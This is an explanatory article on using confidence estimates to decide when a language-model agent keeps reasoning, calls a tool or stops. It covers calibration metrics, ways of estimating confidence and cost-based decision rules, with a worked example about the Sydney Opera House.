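# Using a Model's Confidence to Decide When an AI Agent Should Think More, Call a Tool or Stop

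## Agents, confidence and calibration

Confidence-based control of an AI agent means estimating how likely the agent's current answer or action is to be right and using that estimate to choose what the agent does next. The agent is a language model (a program that continues text one token, or piece of a word, at a time) running in a loop. It reasons, acts through tools such as a web search or a command line, reads the results, and repeats this until the task ends. Each pass requires a decision about whether more reasoning is worth the extra computation, and whether to look up a fact, ask the user or stop.

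Researchers have estimated the confidence of language models for years, mostly to attach a score to a finished answer. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems that use the score while the model is still working to change what happens next.

### One question through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A program sends the user's request to the model as part of a prompt. The model then writes either a final message or a tool call, which is a request naming a tool and its inputs. If it writes a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call.

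The opera house question passes through at least five points where the next move is open.

1. The model could write "55" straight away, from memory. Or it could first write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer.
2. In that reasoning it recalls that Jørn Utzon designed the building, that he was born in 1918 and that the opening was in 1973. Subtraction gives 55, or 54 if his birthday fell later in the year than the opening. The model could settle for 55 here or spend more text trying to recall the month.
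3. If the month won't come, the model could call the search tool. It could also guess.
4. The search returns a biography with the date 9 April 1918. The opening was in October, so the answer is 55. The agent could finish now or look for a second page to confirm the first.
5. The last message need not be an answer. Utzon left the project in 1966 and Peter Hall finished the interiors, so the agent might ask which of them the user has in mind, and no amount of searching would settle that. Had the searches failed, it might decline to answer.

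An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its steps, with the results it received. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state, a_t is the action at step t and o_t is what the tool or the environment sends back. The opera house trajectory is very short, but others are much longer. In describing the loop in its own agent toolkit, Anthropic gives the example of a code reorganisation that chains dozens of tool calls. The choices listed above recur at each call.

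In a plain agent, what the model writes next determines whether the agent thinks more, calls a tool or stops, with no explicit decision step. The developer adds some crude limits. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer cap the number of passes or the money spent, set how much reasoning the model applies, and require approval before a tool runs. A cap on passes applies regardless of how the task is going. In Anthropic's worked example, the agent runs a failing test, reads two files, edits one, reruns the test and reports success. A cap of two passes would have ended that run just before the edit.

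A controller is a rule that uses a confidence signal to choose the agent's next action. A confidence signal is any number taken as an estimate of how likely the model's answer or action is to be right. It might come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, from a percentage the model writes when asked, or from how often repeated attempts agree. The simplest controller has a single threshold, the value of the signal at which the action changes. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent replies "55" if the signal is at least 0.8 and searches otherwise. Some controllers are a few lines of code outside the model, while others are behaviors the model learned in training.

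A confidence signal also has to refer to a specific claim or outcome. The chance that 1918 is the right birth year, the chance that a search will find the month, and the chance that the user ends up with the right age are different quantities. For this reason, Lin and colleagues distinguish success at one step from success of the whole trajectory.

### What the decisions cost

OpenAI bills a model's hidden reasoning tokens at the output rate and says a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so 500 tokens of reasoning cost one cent and 20,000 cost 40 cents. A web search costs one cent, plus the cost of the text it retrieves, which is billed as input. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which adds about a cent at the input price of $4 per million.

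At these prices, looking up Utzon's birthday and reading one page costs about two cents, the same as 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Whether the search saves money depends on what the model would have done without it. If the model could already have given the date, the two cents are wasted, and the page then stays in the conversation, where Anthropic charges for it as input again on later turns (at a discount, if the developer has switched on caching). If the model would otherwise have reasoned unproductively for 20,000 tokens, the search saves most of 40 cents. Over a million questions, the difference between 500 and 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question comes to $390,000.

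OpenAI advises developers to use its second-highest reasoning setting only when their own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the added delay and cost.

Some of an agent's mistakes can't be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of expensive bookings, database changes and irreversible commands. Its running example is an agent booking a flight, which has to either finalise the reservation or first ask about dates, budget and layovers. An unnecessary question takes the traveller a few seconds to answer, while a wrong ticket may cost them the fare. A confidence score computed at the end of the trajectory doesn't help, because the agent has already bought the ticket by then.

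### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be good in two quite different ways, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 of which should be right. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, a calibrated signal satisfies Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the signal takes. Calibration can only be judged over a group of answers, because a single answer given at 0.8 is either right or wrong.

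Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, means that right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving them all doesn't change the ranking.

Each property has its own measure. The usual one for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages those gaps with more weight on fuller bins:

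ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. The best possible score is zero.

For ranking the usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name hides a simple idea. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence. Ties get half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out, so

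AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. An overconfident signal gives 0.98 to every right answer and 0.92 to every wrong one, while a flat signal gives 0.70 to all of them.

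ECE is calculated here with twenty bins, each 0.05 wide. The overconfident signal's values fall into two of them. The bin holding the 70 right answers has an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.02. The bin holding the 30 wrong answers has an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.92. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.29, which is very bad. The flat signal's values all fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0.

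AUROC compares the confidence of a right answer with that of a wrong one across all 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The overconfident signal gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. The flat signal gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, and each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| | Overconfident signal | Flat signal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 70 right answers | 0.98 | 0.70 |
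| Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| ECE (twenty bins) | 0.29 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.254 | 0.210 |

A controller can use either signal by answering when confidence is above a threshold and searching when it is below. With the threshold at 0.95, the overconfident signal separates the answers perfectly, so the agent gives the 70 right answers and searches in the 30 cases where its answer is wrong. But if a developer takes the numbers at face value and sets the threshold at 0.8, expecting answers above it to be at least 80% likely to be right, the agent gives all 100 answers, including the 30 wrong ones. With the flat signal, any threshold makes the agent either always search or never search, which the developer could have arranged without a confidence signal.

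The flat signal's fault is more serious. Someone with a set of answers already marked right or wrong can recalibrate the overconfident signal, reading 0.98 as almost certainly right and 0.92 as almost certainly wrong, without changing the ranking. Recalibration can't give the flat signal a ranking, because any rule applied to a constant gives another constant. The flat signal does indicate that about 30 in every 100 answers will be wrong, which helps in planning a budget but not in deciding which answers to check.

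The Brier score depends on both properties, but in this example it favours the flat signal. Lin and colleagues cite the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 result that the score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall accuracy. Lower scores are better. The overconfident signal scores 0.254 − 0.210 + 0.210 = 0.254, and the flat signal scores 0 − 0 + 0.210 = 0.210. The overconfident signal gets the largest reward possible on these answers, but its calibration penalty is larger still. A developer who compared the signals on the Brier score alone would therefore choose the flat one, which can't guide an agent's decisions because it doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones.

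A weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of twenty, the confidence values 0.92 and 0.98 fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.962 and the accuracy is 0.70. The ECE of the overconfident signal then drops from 0.29 to 0.262, even though the answers and their confidence values are the same. Comparing ECE figures from papers that used different bins is therefore risky.

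Something close to the flat signal occurs with real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small open-weight models and found that their stated confidence, once recalibrated, had a low ECE because it clustered near the models' overall accuracy, but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

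There is some disagreement about whether calibration or ranking should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that every benchmark should report calibration. They consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. They also concede that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy. Prioritizing calibration makes sense when a person reads the confidence score, or when a controller weighs it against a known cost, as in "search if the chance of error times the harm exceeds two cents", because an inaccurate chance of error makes that calculation wrong. Ranking matters more when a developer has tuned the controller's threshold on past answers, because the controller then needs right answers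 to score above the threshold and wrong ones below it.

A good AUROC can be misleading, depending on which answers it was computed on. Zhang and colleagues note that signals with good overall calibration often fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the *same* question. Suppose a signal gives 0.9 to every draft answer on easy questions, where 90% of drafts are right, and 0.4 to every draft on hard questions, where 40% are. This signal is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard drafts it has a respectable AUROC of about 0.77. A controller could use it to decide which questions need a search, but not to choose between drafts for the same question. If the model has drafted both "54" and "55" for Utzon's age, both drafts get the same score.

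## Where the confidence estimate comes from

A developer can estimate an agent's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's own statement of how sure it is, its answers when the question is repeated, its internal activations, or a check that runs outside the model. Token probabilities and activations are often unavailable because many commercial models return only text, as Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

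### Token probabilities

To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Every factor is below 1, so a long answer gets a low product even if each word was a near certainty. The geometric mean removes most of this effect:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

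Here L is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. Papers often report the average log-probability instead. This is the logarithm of c, so it ranks answers in the same order.

If the model writes Utzon's birthday as the three tokens "9", "April" and "1918", with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the product is 0.513 and the geometric mean is 0.80. The geometric mean is high even though the day has a probability of only 0.6. Using the lowest token probability instead would reflect that uncertainty.

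Entropy also counts the tokens the model didn't pick. At each position it is H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for reading models' outputs side by side, shows a position in a Gemini response with an entropy of 2.315 bits, about the same as an even choice among five tokens. The token the model picked there had a probability of 11.76%. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the highest entropy in an answer was a better guide than the average, which fits the birthday example.

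These signals require no computation beyond generating the answer. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested the average log-probability on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.681 on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam, and 0.782 on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. Nguyen also trained a classifier on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions to predict from the question alone whether the model would succeed. It scored 0.662 on MMLU-Pro but 0.546 on TriviaQA, little better than chance, because it had learned which kinds of exam question were easy and this didn't help with TriviaQA's questions.

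Token probabilities can understate a model's confidence when the model can word the same answer in several ways. If a model is asked for someone's age and gives "55" a probability of 0.5 and "fifty-five" 0.45, it has put 0.95 on that age, but neither wording has a probability above 0.5.

A chain of thought causes a different problem, because the reasoning has usually fixed the answer before the model writes it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a rule that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, a model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer was therefore more likely to be wrong when the other five signals were equal. Althoubi attributes this to the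 log-probability measuring how firmly the reasoning had fixed the answer. The evidence is narrow, because the sign didn't flip in the 32-billion-parameter version. A negative weight alongside five other signals also doesn't mean that the log-probability alone would rank wrong answers above right ones.

Entropy needs a further adjustment for tool calls. Much of a tool call is fixed formatting or text copied from the prompt, where entropy is very low, while free-form reasoning has high entropy even when the next action is obvious. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) therefore computes entropy over its agent's 17 possible actions (16 tools and a reply to the user). The result measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the actions. It is low when nearly all the probability is on one action, even if that action is wrong.

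### Stated confidence and the probability of "True"

Asking the model to state its confidence works with any provider. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares three prompt formats, which request an answer with a confidence score, two candidate answers with a probability for each, or a set of candidates whose probabilities sum to 1. On open-ended questions, the set includes "None of the above". The third format makes it harder for the model to assign 95% to its top candidate, because every other candidate needs some of the probability.

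Asking a model to state its confidence adds a few tokens, but the numbers it gives are often near the top of the scale. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models that read images as well as text and found that 80.7% of the readable stated confidences were the maximum value, whether the answer was right or wrong. The software could not read a confidence in 9.6% of responses.

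Kadavath and colleagues introduced an alternative in 2022. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True" instead of any generated text. If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This signal, usually written P(True), varies smoothly and needs no text parsing. It requires access to token probabilities and a second, short call to the model.

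Before the model answered, Nguyen asked it whether it was confident it could answer correctly, and read the probability of "YES". This took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, against 1.5 to 4.8 seconds for the log-probability, which can't be computed until the model has answered. But it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones less reliably, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.64 on MMLU-Pro.

The signal also changed with the rest of the prompt. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.562 with the question alone and 0.599 when Nguyen added retrieved text that closely matched the question. It fell to 0.511 when Nguyen also added looser matches. An agent's prompt fills up with retrieved text as it works, so a threshold set on questions alone may not suit the same model after several searches.

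### Agreement among sampled answers

A developer can also send the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and count how often the answers match. Suppose ten samples of the opera house question give "55" four times, "fifty-five" twice, "55 years old" once, "54" twice and "56" once. Seven of the ten agree on 55, so the agreement is 0.7.

A computer that compares strings would find five different answers there and report at most 0.4. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by first grouping the samples by meaning. A second, smaller model judges whether one sentence implies another, and sentences with the same meaning go into one group. The signal is the entropy over the groups:

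SE = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

P(g) is group g's share of the samples or, where token probabilities are available, its share of their total probability. The ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, which gives an entropy of 1.16 bits. Treating each string as a separate answer would give 2.12 bits, and the extra 0.96 bits would come only from differences in wording. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains, most later methods have the same two steps. They compare the answers in pairs, then combine the comparisons into one number.

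Sampling needs only the model's text output, but every sample costs as much as the original answer. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, ten samples with 2,000 tokens of reasoning each cost 40 cents. Looking up Utzon's birthday costs about two cents, so for a question like this one, estimating confidence by sampling would cost about twenty times as much as looking up the answer.

Agreement between samples doesn't reveal an error when the model makes the same mistake every time. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that all fifteen samples shared.

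Reasoning seems to make shared errors more common. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, on five benchmarks, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On 500 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Differences in training can't explain the rise because the weights were identical in both modes. Even so, agreement between answers was the strongest single signal in the study.

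### When two actions count as the same

Two sentences mean the same if each implies the other, but actions aren't true or false, so they have to be compared by their effects. Those effects depend on the state of the world when the actions run. Searches for "Utzon birthday" and "Jørn Utzon date of birth" probably return the same page. Bookings for 9 April and 9 May are nearly identical as text but put the traveller on different flights. A command to delete a file by its short name does the same as one with the full path only if the agent is in the file's folder.

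The implication test used to group sentences works less well on tool calls than exact text matching. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) computed semantic entropy over the calls of one 7-billion-parameter model. Grouping the calls with an implication model gave an AUROC of 0.60, while grouping only calls with identical text gave 0.75 and took much less compute.

Exact matching can also be too strict, although it did better on average when *GraphACM* (2026) compared it with matching only the command in three simulated environments. Requiring the arguments to match too raised the average AUROC from 0.794 to 0.811. Most of the gain came from ALFWorld, a text-based household where "go to" makes up 41% to 60% of the steps and the real decision is where to go. Ignoring the arguments worked slightly better in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through 173 to 227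 distinct functions and the function name carries most of the information.

A large model can also do the matching. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge 2,640 pairs of tool calls. The model labelled 97.6% of the identical pairs as equivalent. It labelled as contradictory 93.9% of the pairs with the same tool but different arguments, and all of the pairs with different tools. Exact matching would have given nearly the same labels without calling a model. It is harder to recognise that two differently written calls have the same effect, and the only evidence that GPT-4.1 can do this is a hand check of 30 pairs, in which it matched the human label on 29.

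### Hidden-state probes

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to read a confidence signal from them. In the simplest version, the developer collects answers already marked right or wrong, saves the activations h at the last token of each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

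c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Once trained, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. It does require access to the activations, which in practice means an open-weight model, and a new probe for each model.

A probe may learn features of its training questions instead of features that indicate a correct answer. Althoubi set up confidence signals on one mathematics benchmark and applied them to four others. The probe's AUROC fell for six of the eight models, by as much as 0.211, and rose for the other two.

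*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) derives a confidence signal without using marked answers. It starts from lists of words that express doubt or certainty and finds the directions in the activations that make the model more likely to produce each kind. Subtracting the certainty directions from the doubt directions gives four axes, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The signal is how far the activations point towards doubt when the reasoning ends, multiplied by the average token entropy of the reasoning. Pushing the activations along these axes while the model was writing made it hedge on simple questions, which is some evidence that the axes affect the model's behaviour and don't merely correlate with it.

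### Checks from outside the model

All four signals come from the model that wrote the answer, so a false belief in the model can distort all of them. An outside check may not share that error. For a coding agent, the obvious check is to run the tests. A failing test is strong evidence of a fault in the code or the test, but a passing test is evidence only about the behavior it covers. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may repeat any misreading of the request that affected the code.

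A verifier is a second model that judges the answer or attempts the question itself. Wang and Zhang cite a finding by Xue and colleagues that even a verifier weaker than the original model added useful information. The confidence estimate can also come from a reward model, which developers train to score the quality of answers. Zhang and colleagues list systems that use these scores to choose between chains of thought. A reward score isn't a probability, so a controller that needs a probability has to convert the score using answers already marked right or wrong.

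External information can also be misleading. Nguyen tried estimating confidence from the similarity between a question and the closest entries in a knowledge base, expecting well-covered questions to be easier. The AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.43, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. The knowledge base came from the same exam as the questions, and its closest matches were in subjects that were hard for the models, such as law and engineering.

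### How the signals compare

Wang and Zhang ran 24 methods that need only text on four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They drew 500 questions from each of four sets. Three of the sets call for free answers: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation). The model reasoned before answering, repeated sampling meant five samples, and GPT-5.1 marked the free answers. These are averages over the four models and the three free-answer sets:

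| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "I am not very sure", converted to numbers | 0.698 | 0.254 |
| One stated confidence | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, summing to 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| SelfCheckGPT: how far five samples support the answer | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, averaged over five samples | 0.825 | 0.086 |
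| SteerConf: stated confidence under cautious and confident prompts | 0.826 | 0.162 |

Asking for several candidates in a single response came within about a point of the best pure agreement method, at roughly a fifth of the price. The wording of the request matters most when the model is weak. Qwen3-4B got only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions right, and its ECE there was 0.64 when it stated a single confidence and 0.20 when it gave probabilities for several candidates. The ECE figures for semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT deserve less weight because their raw scores had to be rescaled into probabilities.

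Extra samples sometimes made calibration worse. On CoQA, where GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, averaging its stated confidence over five samples raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.01 to 0.11. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few outliers pulled the average below the true accuracy. SteerConf did even worse with the same model and dataset, with an ECE of 0.44, because GPT-5-mini followed its cautious prompts too readily.

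The ranking changed on TruthfulQA, which is multiple choice. Semantic entropy dropped to 0.692, while a method that has the model explain every option before comparing them reached 0.858.

Chance also caps the AUROC on multiple-choice tests, because nothing in a model's output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives the cap. If a model has accuracy a, the chance rate is r, and it either knows an answer or guesses evenly, then it knows a fraction K = (a − r) / (1 − r) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

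K/a + ½ (1 − K) r/a

Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. That gives K = 0.18 and a maximum AUROC of 0.735. Its agreement signal had an AUROC of 0.605, which is low compared with a perfect score of 1 but rather better relative to that maximum.

Open-weight models allow comparisons that include internal signals, and two from autumn 2026 seem to conflict over entropy. Althoubi took eight samples per problem and found AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for agreement, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for the entropy of the answer tokens. Braun and colleagues tested three reasoning models on four benchmarks and found AUROCs of 0.678 for semantic entropy with ten samples and 0.673 for token entropy from a single response. The difference is probably due to which tokens they measured. Braun and colleagues averaged entropy over the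 whole chain of thought, while the solution could still take different routes, whereas Althoubi measured it on the answer, after the route was settled. The tasks also differ, and much of Althoubi's data consists of short numerical answers, which are the easiest kind to compare. For a developer with access to token probabilities, the entropy of the reasoning is the signal to try first because it needs only one response.

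### When a signal is mostly answer length

In the same experiment, Braun and colleagues scored each response by its number of tokens, treating longer responses as less reliable. This score had an AUROC of 0.686, higher than both kinds of entropy. Length helps predict errors because models write more on hard problems and get more of them wrong. Another confidence signal can therefore get a good AUROC just because it correlates with length.

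To separate the two, they sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length and computed the AUROC within each. The AUROC of length itself fell to 0.524, as expected. A method that reruns the model with small random changes to its weights fell from 0.696 to about 0.60, and a direction in the activations fitted to labelled examples fell from 0.688 to about 0.63. Token entropy, semantic entropy and the doubt-based signal of Braun and colleagues each fell by less than 0.02, and the doubt-based signal remained the highest at 0.69. P(True) also fell only slightly, but it had started at 0.567.

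Althoubi found the same effect in a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait". For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the count's AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after a correction for length, where 0.5 is chance. A controller that stopped reasoning when the count got too high would do little more than enforce a fixed token budget.

Automatic grading can make a confidence signal look more accurate than it is. Many studies grade answers by how many words they share with a reference answer. If the reference is "55", the reply "He was 55 when it opened" is right, but only one of its six words matches. A common overlap score gives it 0.29, which counts as wrong under the usual pass mark of 0.5. The longer reply also has a lower total probability, so the signal appears to have predicted an error even though the answer was right.

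Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight signals with seven grading methods and found that the ranking of the signals depended on the grading method. Response length alone was competitive under word-overlap grading but came last when a language model graded the answers. Of the grading methods, language models agreed most closely with human graders on 450 answers. Althoubi's results on open-ended mathematics don't have this problem, because exact matching of numbers ignores length. The multiple-choice results are partly affected, because responses that the grader couldn't match to an option counted as wrong and tended to be longer, especially from the Gemma models. This makes length look like a better signal there than it is.

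The five families differ in what they require and in how they fail:

| Family | Access | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | None beyond the answer | Depend on wording; on the answer tokens, may show only how firmly the reasoning committed |
| Stated confidence and P(True) | Text for a stated figure, token probabilities for P(True) | A few tokens or one short call | Stated figures bunch near the top; both can shift with the prompt |
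| Agreement among samples | Text | A full answer per sample, plus the comparisons | Misses errors the model repeats; needs a rule for "same", which is hard for actions |
| Hidden-state probes | Activations and, usually, marked answers | Training once, then very little | May fail on new kinds of question |
| Outside checks | A test, a second model or a reward model | From one test run to a second full answer | Cover only what the check examines |

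## From confidence to a decision

Whether a confidence of 0.75 is high enough to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on the drawbacks of the alternatives. The simplest alternative is to give no answer.

### Answer or decline

The standard rule comes from pattern recognition, where a program reading handwritten digits, for example, can name a digit or reject the image. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best possible rule for rejecting. The version in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* is to reject an input when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from rejecting.

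Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, d the cost of declining and c the confidence. Answering has an expected cost of L(1 − c), so the agent should answer when

L(1 − c) < d, which is the same as c > 1 − d/L

If the penalty for a wrong answer (L) is 10 and the penalty for declining (d) is 3, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.7. The threshold depends only on the penalties, so a better model will clear it more often but won't change it. On an exam that gives blanks and wrong answers the same mark, d equals L, so the threshold is zero and guessing always makes sense.

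The rule treats c as a true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can instead choose the threshold using past answers marked right or wrong.

### Answer or call a tool

Now suppose the agent can call a tool. A wrong answer has a penalty of 10, a call has a penalty of 1, and the agent is right 90% of the time after a call. Answering directly has an average penalty of 10(1 − c). Calling the tool has an average penalty of 2, which is 1 for the call plus 10 × 0.1 for the errors that remain. The agent should call the tool when 10(1 − c) is more than 2, which is when c is below 0.8.

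At a confidence of 0.85 the call would still make the answer more reliable, but the extra five points of accuracy save only 0.5 and the call costs 1. If k is the cost of the call and a is the accuracy after it, the agent should call when

c < a − k/L

| Wrong answer costs | Call costs | Accuracy after the call | Call when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 90% | 0.89 |
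| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 0.50 |

Higher stakes raise the threshold towards 0.9 but never past it, because when the model's confidence is above 0.9, the call would make the answer worse. L is the hard number to choose. A search and one page cost about two cents at the prices given earlier, so if a cost of 1 in this example stands for two cents, a wrong age for Utzon costs 20 cents. The developer has to decide whether that is realistic.

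If the agent can also decline, it only ever needs whichever of calling and declining has the lower loss, because neither loss changes with confidence. Calling has a loss of 2, so the agent should never decline if declining has a loss of 3, and should never call if declining has a loss of 1.5. This happens because the example unrealistically assumes 90% accuracy after a call for every question.

### Why low confidence isn't enough

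With the same costs, here are three questions for which a search would help by different amounts. The probabilities are invented.

| Question | Confidence now | Accuracy after a search | Cost of answering | Cost of searching first | Saving from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What year did the Sydney Opera House open? | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| How old was Utzon when it opened? | 0.60 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
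| What did Utzon eat for lunch that day? | 0.02 | 0.03 | 9.8 | 10.7 | −0.9 |

The net benefit of a search is 10(a − c) − 1, where a − c is the gain in accuracy, so a search is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than ten points. A controller that searches whenever confidence is below 0.8 makes the right decision on the first two questions but the wrong one on the third. It may also repeat that mistake, because a failed search leaves confidence low, which triggers another search. The agent should stop on both the easy question and the hopeless one. It should answer the easy question and, if it can, decline to answer the hopeless one.

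This is an application of the value of information, which *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) credits Howard with first quantifying. The value of information is the expected result of the best decision after learning something, minus the expected result of the best decision now. Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is about it. If the model knows that Utzon's birthday was in April but not which day, looking up the day has no value, because he was 55 at the opening whichever day it was. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that the best clarifying question may not be about what the agent is least sure of.

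Reasoning can change the agent's decision even though it brings in no outside information. Russell and Wefald extended the idea to computations in their theory of rational metareasoning, which treats each computation as an action with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computation involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take more time than the gain justifies, and those that can't make a difference. The opera house's opening year is an example of the first kind, and Utzon's lunch is close to the second.

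For an agent, "continuing in the best way" can mean taking several steps before any of them pays off. Suppose a search returns only a list of links, and reading a page is a separate step. The search alone can't settle Utzon's age, so a controller that looks only one step ahead counts its cost but no benefit, and skips it. Yet the search and the page together may well be worth the two cents they cost. Looking further ahead fixes this, but computing the value of each sequence uses resources that could have gone into the task.

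Recent work applies this view to language models. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) studies agents that operate graphical interfaces and applies it to reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking results, all of which add delay. Some evidence suggests that models don't do this weighing well by themselves. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models with a shared token budget respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth.

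### The intervention advantage

In a long task the alternative to carrying on may be to hand over to a stronger model, undo a step or quit. Lin and colleagues compare these with a quantity called the intervention advantage:

A_i(h_t) = E[U | do(i), h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t]

Here h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, i is the intervention, and U is the utility, a score for how well the task turns out. do(i) means that the system carries out the intervention at step t. This differs from averaging over past runs in which the agent chose the intervention, because it may have done so on easier or harder tasks. If U already includes costs, the intervention is worthwhile when A is positive.

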